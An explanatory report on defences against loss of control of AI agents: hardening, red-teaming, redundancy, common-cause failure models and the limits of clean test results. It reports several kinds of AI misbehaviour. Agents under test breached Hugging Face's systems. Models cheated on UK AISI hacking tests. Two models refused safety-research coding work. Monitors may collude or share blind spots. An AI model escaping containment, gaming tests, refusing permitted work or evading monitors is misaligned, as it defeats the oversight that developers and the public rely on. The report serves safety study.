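# Hardening, red-teaming and redundancy as defences against loss of control of AI, and how far they reduce catastrophic risk

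## What is loss of control, and what are the defences against it?

Loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that "humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system", in the words of *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, released this statement in September 2026 with its first brief on the subject. Most of the concern is about AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools, such as running code or sending requests, over many steps.

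The people who build and run such agents try to keep control of them partly with measures from older branches of engineering. They make the computers and services around the agent harder to compromise (hardening), attack their own safeguards to find weak points (red-teaming), and set up backups for essential functions (redundancy). Much of the appeal of these measures is that they can all work even if training has left the agent with the wrong goals.

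The panel's definition is broad. If an agent escaped from a test environment and staff needed an afternoon to cut it off, the event would arguably count, because they could not reliably stop it during that time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, reserves the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It treats present-day misbehaviour as something different. In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. That breach fits the broad definition at most. Scientific American described the disclosed damage, which involved several credentials and some internal datasets, as limited.

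The main difference between a contained incident and a catastrophe is whether people can recover from it. If an agent corrupts a company's files, the company can switch the agent off and restore them. But if the agent has copied its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to computers in several countries, switching off the original is not enough, because anyone who holds a copy can run it. If the copies also interfere with power grids or payment systems, the harm may grow faster than people can repair it.

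Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues report that some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Others think them implausible, either because AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Since monitoring is a safeguard, the dispute over the risk is partly about how well the defences work. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the page introducing the brief by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives no estimate of the probability or timing of severe loss of control.

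### Three conditions, and where a defence can act

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel and chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, says loss of control becomes possible when an AI system has a misaligned goal, is capable of pursuing it, and operates in an environment that lets it do so.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It can arise without malice, because developers shape a model by training and cannot fully predict what it will learn. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it can arise. In the first, developers reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, but no more accurate. In the second, the system draws the wrong general lesson from sound examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that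 always sat in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Bengio and colleagues call this condition "harmful propensity", a slightly broader term that also covers a system that someone has told to undermine control.

The capability condition includes planning over long periods, hiding actions from monitors and evading attempts to shut the system down. Assessments of these abilities have changed quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not combine them well enough, or for long enough, to cause loss of control in their strict sense. In September Bengio said of the Hugging Face breach that all three conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The two judgements are compatible because the breach was not a loss of control in the strict sense, but the gap between current systems and that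 threshold has narrowed.

Bengio and colleagues identify three features of the environment: how critical the systems are that the agent touches, what channels it has to the world (access), and what it is authorised to do (permissions). An agent with access to cloud computing could set up new machines for itself or send model weights elsewhere, whereas a customer-service chatbot could not.

Loss of control needs all three conditions, so removing any one would prevent it, but some are harder to remove than others. Capability is hard to remove because customers pay for it. Goals are hard to set and to check, and Bengio and colleagues call alignment, the work of giving AI systems the intended goals, an open scientific problem. The environment is easier to change, because developers and everyone else can do so with tools they already understand. Hardening and redundancy work mostly by changing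 the environment.

How to divide the blame among the conditions is disputed. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats the breach primarily as a failure of the model's alignment. They argue that it was a failure of corporate and environmental oversight, and they want more attention to corporate liability and less to technical fixes. The objection has force because misalignment calls for research on training, whereas poor oversight calls for security practices that already exist. But the panel also gives overlooked basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. It differs from its critics in regarding the agents' goals as the graver concern.

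### Hardening, red-teaming and redundancy

Hardening means changing a computer system or service so that it is harder to break into, misuse or disable. A bank hardens a cash machine by bolting it to the floor, putting the electronics in a steel case and removing unneeded sockets. An AI developer hardens its own systems by cutting network connections, withholding passwords an agent doesn't need, and running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it.

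Hardening can also extend to the hospitals, banks, utilities and software projects that an escaped agent might reach. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026, lists decades-old weaknesses there, including insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance and recovery. OpenAI has an interest in the remedy because it sells the kind of AI it wants defenders to have, but the weaknesses are real. Repairing them raises the level of capability an agent would need to do serious harm. Unlike a developer's sandbox, such repairs protect against agents from any source, including developers who take few precautions.

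Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system or its safeguards fail, in order to find the weaknesses first. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team played the enemy. Red-teamers can attack the model itself, looking for situations in which it behaves badly, or they can attack the barriers around it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes using the company's strongest models to attack its own containment. Red-teaming improves safety only if the developer repairs the weaknesses it finds. These repairs may act on the model's goal, through retraining, or on its environment, for example by closing a gap in the sandbox.

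Redundancy means having more than one way to do an essential job, so that the job still gets done if one fails. Cars have two separate hydraulic brake circuits, so the driver can still stop if one leaks. For AI, the essential job may be a safeguard, such as shutting an agent down, or a service that people depend on, such as a hospital's records. Redundancy changes what happens after something else goes wrong, but doesn't change an agent's goals or abilities.

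These measures serve different moments in the course of an incident, which engineers commonly break into five stages.

| Stage | Example with an AI agent | Measures that serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | The developer trains the model on computers with no internet connection | Hardening of the developer's systems, with red-teaming beforehand |
| Detect | A monitor raises an alarm when the agent reaches a forbidden network | More than one monitor; red-teaming of the monitors |
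| Stop | Staff, or an automatic rule, halt the agent | More than one way to shut it down |
| Limit | A stolen password opens one system instead of all of them | Hardening inside and outside the developer |
| Recover | A company rebuilds its services from clean copies | Back-ups and substitute services |

OpenAI's practice at the end of 2026 shows how the early stages fit together. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article on a statement the company made on November 18, reports that OpenAI trains its models in an environment without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically. For research workloads, OpenAI can also halt the model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is fast for a human organisation but slow compared with software, which can send thousands of requests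 in half a minute. The 35 seconds also exclude the time it takes to notice the problem, since they begin only when someone gives the order.

### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that harm follows only if all of them fail. The term comes from the military. An army that relies on a single line is lost when that line breaks, so commanders learned to place positions one behind another. An attacker who got through the first would then reach the next with less strength and less surprise. The German army reorganised its defences on the Western Front in this way in 1917.

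Nuclear engineers took up the idea after the Second World War. In a typical power reactor, radioactive material would have to escape from a ceramic fuel pellet, a metal tube, a sealed steel cooling circuit and a containment building to reach the public. In 1996 advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency set out five levels of defence for such plants, from preventing abnormal operation, through detecting and controlling it, to managing severe accidents and protecting people nearby after a release. These levels resemble the five stages in the table because both follow an accident from its first cause to its last effect. Aviation similarly relies on duplicate flight systems, two pilots, checklists, warning devices and air traffic control.

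The best-known picture of defence in depth is the Swiss cheese model, which the British psychologist James Reason developed from 1990 onwards while studying accidents in complex organisations. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes in it. Some holes are active failures, the slips and shortcuts of the people operating the system. Others are latent conditions, such as a flawed design or a cut in the maintenance budget, which may go unnoticed for years. The holes open, close and shift over time. When a hazard passes through one slice, the next usually stops it, and an accident happens only when holes in every slice line up.

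Reason's model changed how investigators think about blame by leading them to look for the older decisions behind the last person's mistake. It also explains why safeguards don't have to be perfect, provided that they have different weaknesses. This condition matters because a common-cause failure, a single event or flaw, can disable several safeguards at once. For example, a broken brake pedal makes both of a car's hydraulic circuits useless.

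AI developers have adopted both defence in depth and the Swiss cheese picture of it. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (November 2025) recorded that developers were adopting the approach to limit the effect of individual safeguard failures. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, includes its own Swiss cheese diagram. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes layers of this kind: training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and tracking what happens after release. OpenAI's November 2026 statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, uses the heading "Defense in depth across the model lifecycle" for measures from sandboxes during research to monitoring after release, followed by incident response and disclosure. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a chapter on control followed by one on societal resilience,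 which includes incident response. A companion text on agents lists "least privilege" (giving an agent no more access than its task needs) and "interruptibility" among its principles.

Not all of these layers address loss of control. Refusal training and filters on users' requests are largely meant to stop people from misusing a model, and they do little against an agent that pursues a goal of its own without any harmful request. Isolation, monitoring of the agent's actions and a reliable means of shutdown address loss of control more directly. A developer with many defences against misuse can therefore still have few against misalignment. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, suggests starting with the layered safeguards used in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, but warns that such practices may not be enough as agents become more capable and harder to monitor.

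### Making a risk less likely, less severe, or zero

Engineers often express a risk as the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. If an incident has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in a given year and would cost $10 million, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. A stronger sandbox that halves the probability would cut this to $50,000, as would back-ups that halve the damage. Prevention reduces the probability, while limiting the damage and recovering from it reduce the severity. Detecting and stopping an agent can reduce either, depending on whether the alarm comes before or during the harm.

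For contained incidents, the two kinds of reduction are more or less interchangeable, and a company can choose the cheaper. This is no longer true when the harm is irreversible, because nobody can average a permanent catastrophe over many years of good luck or usefully insure against it. A measure that limits severity may then be worth far more than the formula implies, if it lets people recover from an event that would otherwise be irreversible.

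Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the safeguards are in place. Eliminating a risk means bringing the residual risk to zero, which is a different kind of claim from reducing it, even by a very large factor. Developers have not claimed to eliminate risks in neighbouring areas. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, which concerns people who misuse its models for hacking, states that no system can guarantee complete prevention without severely affecting defensive uses. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that Bengio and colleagues found no combination of current methods that entirely eliminates ordinary errors such as invented facts and faulty code. Neither statement is about loss of control, where safeguards must meet a higher standard because one failure could cause a catastrophe. Small residual risks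 also add up over time. If the chance of an irreversible catastrophe were 1 in 1,000 every year, the chance of one within fifty years would be close to 1 in 20.

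## How much safety do extra layers add if they can fail together?

How much an extra safeguard lowers the remaining risk depends on whether it fails in the same situations as the others. Two safeguards are independent if the failure of one doesn't change the probability that the other fails. The probability that both fail is then the product of their separate failure probabilities. If two independent monitors each miss 1 in 100 dangerous actions, only 1 in 10,000 would get past both.

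*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of redundancy in aviation, traces the engineering use of this product rule to the 1950s, when the mathematician John von Neumann was working out how to build a computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He realised that a system with duplicate parts could be more reliable than any one of those parts. The rule later became useful to regulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires each safety-critical element of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, or about 114,000 years, which is too long for any laboratory test to confirm. A manufacturer can reach such a figure on paper by multiplying the measured failure rates of duplicate parts.

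Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to AI. They imagine ten safety techniques, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, and nine of the techniques add no protection. Testing each technique separately would give the same results in both cases, so a developer would have to test them in combination to distinguish the two.

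Most real safeguards lie somewhere between these extremes, and a more general rule covers them:

P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

Suppose a developer uses two monitors that each miss 1 in 100 dangerous actions, and the backup misses half of the actions that get past the first. Together they miss 1 in 200, whereas they would miss 1 in 10,000 if their failures were independent. The backup's overall miss rate is therefore a poor guide to its value, which depends on how often it catches what the first monitor misses. Developers have far fewer of those cases to learn from.

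### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers needed a way to calculate with failures that are partly shared. In 1975 Karl Fleming proposed the beta-factor model, which remains a common first approximation. It assumes that a fraction β (beta) of each layer's failures come from common causes that disable every layer at once, such as a flood or a shared design flaw. The remaining failures strike each layer separately. If there are n layers and each fails with probability Q, the probability that all of them fail is approximately

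P ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

Here βQ is the probability of a common-cause failure, and the rest of the formula is the product rule applied to the other failures.

Suppose three layers each fail 1% of the time, and a tenth of those failures have a common cause that disables all three. The common cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. The chance that all three fail separately at the same time is 0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009, which is less than 1 in a million. All three layers therefore fail together about 1 time in 1,000, about a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

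| Number of layers | All fail together, if independent | All fail together, if a tenth of failures have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The second layer is well worth having because it cuts the joint failure rate by a factor of nine. A fourth layer lowers the rate by less than a tenth of one per cent, because it reduces only the risk of the layers failing independently, which is already tiny. Reducing β helps much more. If only 1% of failures had a common cause, three layers would fail together about 1 time in 9,900, a rate that no number of extra layers could reach with β at 10%. That would still be about a hundred times the rate given by the product rule.

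The model also gives a middle value for Dung and Mai's ten techniques. If a tenth of their failures have a common cause, all ten fail together about 1 time in 100, so they protect only as well as a single technique with that failure rate.

This crude model assumes that every common cause disables all the layers, though some causes disable only two out of three. In its usual form, it also assumes that the layers are alike. Engineers estimate β from records of equipment failures and often get values between about 1% and 10% for industrial hardware. There are no comparable records for AI safeguards, so the 10% used here is only an illustration.

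### Which alignment techniques fail under the same conditions?

Without such records, Dung and Mai tried to work out from theory which techniques are likely to fail together. They chose seven alignment techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them. For each of the 49 pairs, they used published research and their own reasoning to judge whether the condition could make the technique fail.

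Some of the techniques are already widely used. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of those people with an AI system that applies written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the model will surpass it. Representation engineering finds the activity inside a model that is associated with a concept such as honesty, and adjusts it.

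The other three are further from everyday practice. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and a stronger system learns from the combined results. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals in the world.

The seven conditions are:

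- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or loss of performance that the technique brings.
- **Leap:** AI capabilities become extreme, or jump suddenly.
- **Deception:** models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that are supposed to check one another cooperate against people.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
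- **Judging:** evaluating a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalisation:** a model carries its alignment training over to new situations in dangerous ways.

The table below puts Dung and Mai's verdicts into words. In it, "fails" means the condition could defeat the technique, not that it certainly would.

| Technique | Cost | Leap | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging | Generalisation |
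|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | holds | fails | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| RLAIF | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Weak-to-strong | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Debate | unclear | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Representation engineering | holds | holds | fails | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| Scientist AI | fails | unclear | holds | unclear | holds | holds | holds |
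| Iterated amplification | fails | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | fails |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap to add to existing models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. The rows for RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are identical, and RLHF differs only in its resistance to collusion. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to how developers now build models. All three techniques adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a huge body of text, and all rely on someone being able to recognise good work. Under most of these conditions, a developer who used all three would get little more protection than from using one.

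Debate and representation engineering make a better pair because dangerous generalisation is the only condition that could make both fail. But nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model, or that the two techniques can be combined.

The paper's table lists iterated amplification as withstanding deception and collusion, but the text describes it as prone to both. This discrepancy remains in the conference version, Dung and Mai (2026). It matters because Dung and Mai recommend iterated amplification partly for having so few weaknesses, and according to the text it has four, twice as many as representation engineering. A smaller discrepancy concerns Scientist AI, for which a capability leap is "unclear" in the table but a failure mode in the text.

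These verdicts are theoretical judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. A "fails" in two rows means that one condition could defeat both techniques. The table doesn't show how often that would happen, so nobody can use it to calculate β. The analysis also leaves out monitoring and other controls that limit the harm from a misaligned system. These controls may be less likely to fail for the same reasons as training. For instance, cutting a model's internet connection works equally well whether or not human raters can judge its answers. But a sudden leap in capability could weaken the training and the barriers around the model at the same time.

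### How often do separate safeguards fail together?

Programmers have studied this problem for decades. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, separate teams write the same program and a voting mechanism takes the majority answer. The method should be highly reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson reported a large test of that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

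In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only once it had passed 200 random test cases. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

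Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students assumed that they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer's precision is limited. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The common faults involved programs from both universities, so a shared classroom can't explain them. Some parts of a problem seem to be hard for everyone, so people who have never spoken to each other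 make mistakes in the same places.

The extra programs could still have helped. By Knight and Leveson's counts, about four in five individual failures occurred when every other program was right. No more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed together, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time. Knight and Leveson concluded only that such systems may be less reliable than they would be if their programs failed independently, and they cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs. The programs in the experiment were short, and most of the students who wrote them had little experience outside their degrees. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some critics of misdescribing it.

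Separately written programs can share some faults, and identical copies share all of them. The European rocket Ariane 5 carried two guidance units with the same hardware and software, one as a backup for the other. On its first flight, in June 1996, both units failed about 36 seconds after the launch sequence began. According to ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996), the engine nozzles then swung to an extreme position, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself.

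The units had worked on the earlier Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster, which produced a number larger than the software could handle. According to the inquiry's findings, as reproduced by Ladkin (1998), nobody discovered the error because the tests of the guidance equipment had not included the new rocket's trajectory. The spare unit would have helped if a component had broken in the other one, but it gave no protection against a design flaw because it ran the same software and received the same number. Similarly, when an AI developer runs two copies of one model as monitors, the second copy helps if a server crashes, but it has the same blind spots as the first.

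Using different models should help, but by less than if their errors were independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas two models picking at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with a similar design made more of the same errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

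Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), finding that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They also found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. If the trend continues, independent AI monitors will become harder to find as they become more necessary. But both papers predate the leading models of late 2026, and neither measured how often two monitors miss the same dangerous action. The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so it is not a value of β.

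Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of one program because language models have made code so cheap. Cost used to be the main obstacle, since three versions take about three times the work of one. But if one model writes all three, or if different models make mistakes on the same parts of a specification, a two-out-of-three vote will pass the mistakes they share.

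### Can an extra layer make things worse?

The beta-factor model assumes that an extra layer is at worst useless. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that an extra layer can do harm. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts had urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan described three ways more guards could reduce security.

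An extra component can itself introduce a common-cause failure. Downer illustrates this with an aircraft that can fly on a single engine. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight, and 1 in 10 of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of disaster per flight is about 2.8% with two engines and about 3.9% with four, because the extra engines raise the risk of an explosion by more than they lower the risk of losing all power. Boeing reached a similar conclusion, with far smaller probabilities, when it gave the 777 two engines. In a guard force, the equivalent of an explosion is a guard who secretly works for the attackers, and any new recruit could be one. An AI monitor that needs broad access to the systems it watches raises the same concern, since a fault in the monitor or a break-in through it exposes all of them.

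People also take less care when they know that others are checking, which Sagan called social shirking. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. The crash apparently happened because switches were installed upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in reviews of the spacecraft. Machines don't do this, but the staff who review an AI agent's work may take less care once they know that an automated monitor has already passed it.

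Sagan's third concern was overcompensation, in which people offset a gain in safety by taking bigger risks. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's account of the Challenger space shuttle, which exploded in January 1986 after rubber seals in a joint failed in the cold. The joint had a backup seal, and managers who had wanted to postpone the launch changed their minds when an official reminded them of it, but the cold had weakened both seals. Other explanations of the decision stress pressure to launch or NASA's habit of accepting small deviations, so the case is not clear proof of Sagan's point. Confidence in a new monitor could similarly lead managers at an AI company to give an agent permissions that they would otherwise withhold.

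Norman adds that conscientious employees will bypass a safeguard that gets in the way of their work, for example by propping open a locked door. Each new layer of approval for an AI agent gives users another reason to try to bypass the controls.

Sagan's critics accepted that these effects exist but doubted their size. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that the result depends heavily on the assumption about shirking. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is worthless. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value. The force then reached a higher peak than in Sagan's version and eventually declined, but never collapsed. With a reduction of 5%, it became almost perfectly effective and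 stayed so as more guards were added.

Bunn also pointed out benefits of a larger guard force that Sagan had left out. A site with more guards can require two people for every critical task, and one traitor among twenty guards matters less than one among five. We can't tell by reasoning alone which effects are stronger, so Bunn proposed measuring them in the mock attacks that US nuclear facilities already undergo.

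Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, likewise objected that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a growing guard force and found that infiltrators could make security fall after an initial rise. Shirking made this worse, but overcompensation alone did not cause a fall. The simulation assumed that infiltration becomes more likely as the force outgrows managers' ability to vet it. It therefore shows what would happen if Sagan's mechanisms worked as described, but gives no evidence of how strong they are in practice. The debate gives AI developers a reason to check what each new safeguard could break, but not a reason to rely on only one.

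### Choosing layers with different weaknesses

An accident in January 1961 shows both the danger of common causes and the best defence against them, a safety layer that the shared cause does not disable. A B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, recount that this bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more. The last, a simple low-voltage switch, prevented the detonation.

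In the beta-factor model, a fourth layer would have added almost nothing, because the model assumes that a common cause disables every layer. But at Goldsboro, one accident disabled three of the four layers, and the fourth prevented a nuclear detonation. An extra layer can therefore be very valuable if it doesn't share the others' weaknesses.

Engineers try to keep backups from failing together through design diversity, which means building them to do the same job in different ways. They may let separate teams choose their own designs, or require the teams to use different methods. Experiments that Downer reviews suggest that diverse backups are safer than identical ones, but less safe than independent ones would be. Designers with similar training tend to reach similar solutions. Different designs may also share assumptions about normal conditions. For example, engines designed by different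 teams to survive birds of up to four pounds could all fail if they hit a twenty-pound swan.

Backups add more safety if they also use different information. Aircraft can measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, and a fault in one source often leaves the others intact. Two language models that read the same record of an agent's actions are only partly diverse, even if rival companies made them. A model that reads the record and a network device that blocks unapproved connections are much more diverse, because they depend on different information and machinery. The advantage is smaller against an agent that looks for a way past both.

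A developer can also treat disagreement between backups as a warning instead of taking a vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals. If their results differed, the signals turned red. Such a system is still vulnerable to identical errors, but any other error by one program stops the trains instead of causing a crash. Similarly, a developer could pause an AI agent whenever its monitors disagree. This would cause some needless interruptions, which are easier to accept in a research environment than in a hospital.

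Developers still can't multiply the failure probabilities of their layers to get the overall risk. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. Joint failures at those rates are too rare to observe in any feasible test. But developers can look directly for the causes of joint failure. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers search for faults that could disable several parts at once and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make backups different. In an AI company, such a search would cover whatever its safeguards share, including the models behind the monitors, the administrator accounts, the cloud provider and the staff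 who answer the alarms.

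## What can red-teaming show, and what does it miss?

Red-teaming is a search for weaknesses, and its findings depend on where the testers look, what they are allowed to use and when they stop. The testers start by choosing a harm to test for. For example, they might test whether an agent doing routine research could send files to a computer outside the company. This is narrow enough to test because they can check whether a file arrived.

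The developer decides what access and budget the attackers get. Attackers with an ordinary account and no knowledge of the monitoring can show what an agent might manage by luck or persistence. If they have read the monitor's instructions and past alarms, they can show what an agent might do once it has learned how its safeguards work. The budget covers people's time and, increasingly, computing. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found in 2026 that raising the cap on an agent's computing changes how hard a task it can solve, so a safeguard that holds against a small budget may fail against a larger one.

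During the attack, the team records every attempt, including the failures, so that it can work out how often attacks succeed. It should also note which safeguard stopped each failed attempt. If a network filter stopped every attempt, the team has learned nothing about the monitor behind it.

The developer then repairs the defences the team broke. The team repeats its attacks to check the repairs and tries variations on them, since a repair may close one route and leave a similar one open. The system needs another round of testing when the developer introduces a new model or changes the network, because a stronger agent may succeed where its predecessor failed.

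### Abilities, tendencies and safeguards

Red-teamers may test what a model can do, what it tends to do, or whether the safeguards around it hold. To measure an ability such as hacking, they give the model good tools, ask it directly and switch off any filters that would block it. To measure a tendency, they give the model an ordinary task and an opportunity to misbehave, without telling it to misbehave. To test a safeguard, they assume that someone or something wants to get past it, and try to get past it themselves.

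In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research when used as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed cases, but two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused the work. A refusal shows little about what a model would do if it accepted the task.

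Some tests measure what a model can do and others what it tends to do, and it is easy to mistake a good result on one kind for a good result on the other. A model may refrain from hacking only because it lacks the skill, which its successor may have. Tests of ability can mislead too, because a high score may partly reflect shortcuts. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

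Tests of safeguards often report how much effort it takes to defeat them. Safes are rated similarly, by how many minutes they resisted experts with power tools. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, includes such a measurement for AI. The institute's red-teamers took minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in a later generation, an improvement of roughly 40-fold. The full report behind this announcement draws on two years of the institute's research on more than 30 leading systems. Every system tested still had some weakness, and protection varied between companies.

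The increase is real progress, but several hours of expert work would not deter a serious attacker. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated way of defeating the best-defended systems, so attacks may now take less human time. The figure covers people trying to make a model break its rules, so it doesn't indicate how long a sandbox would hold an agent that was trying to leave.

### How much does a clean result rule out?

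When red-teamers find a flaw, they prove that the safeguard can fail. If they manage to send one file outside the company, for example, the developer knows that files can get out. Finding no flaw is much weaker evidence that the safeguard works, because the red-teamers may have been unskilled, short of time or looking in the wrong place.

In the simplest case, statistics can put a number on this weakness. Suppose an agent fails with the same probability p on every task, and that one task has no effect on the next. The probability of n tasks without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, which means solving

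(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is large, the answer is very close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a developer runs 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, an agent that carries out a million tasks a day would fail about 1,000 times a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the developer can't tell from these trials. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about 3 million trials without a failure. Each tenfold improvement takes ten times as many trials, so very low failure rates are impractical to demonstrate this way.

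Even the 0.1% figure holds only if the trials resemble real use. Ideally they would be a random sample of the tasks the agent will meet after release. Red-teamers instead pick cases where they expect trouble. This can make the agent look worse than it would on ordinary tasks, but it doesn't cover situations nobody thought of. Three thousand one-hour tests are also weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it works unattended for a week.

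*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones and colleagues, describes one way to forecast failures that don't appear in a test. For each test question, they estimated the probability that the model would give a harmful answer, even when it was too small for ordinary testing to reveal. They then measured how the highest of these probabilities rose as they added questions, and extended the trend to the far larger number that a model answers after release. Hydrologists similarly use a few decades of records to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. The method could forecast behaviour for up to about a thousand times as many questions as the researchers had tested.

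Such forecasts still depend on real questions resembling the test questions. They would miss a behaviour that becomes likely only in a situation the tests did not include.

### The July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute

Testing can itself put people at risk. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28, 2026. AISI had been comparing two simulated computer networks in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding protected data. It had run the challenge 122 times with seven models. It had given the models open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure what the models could do at their best.

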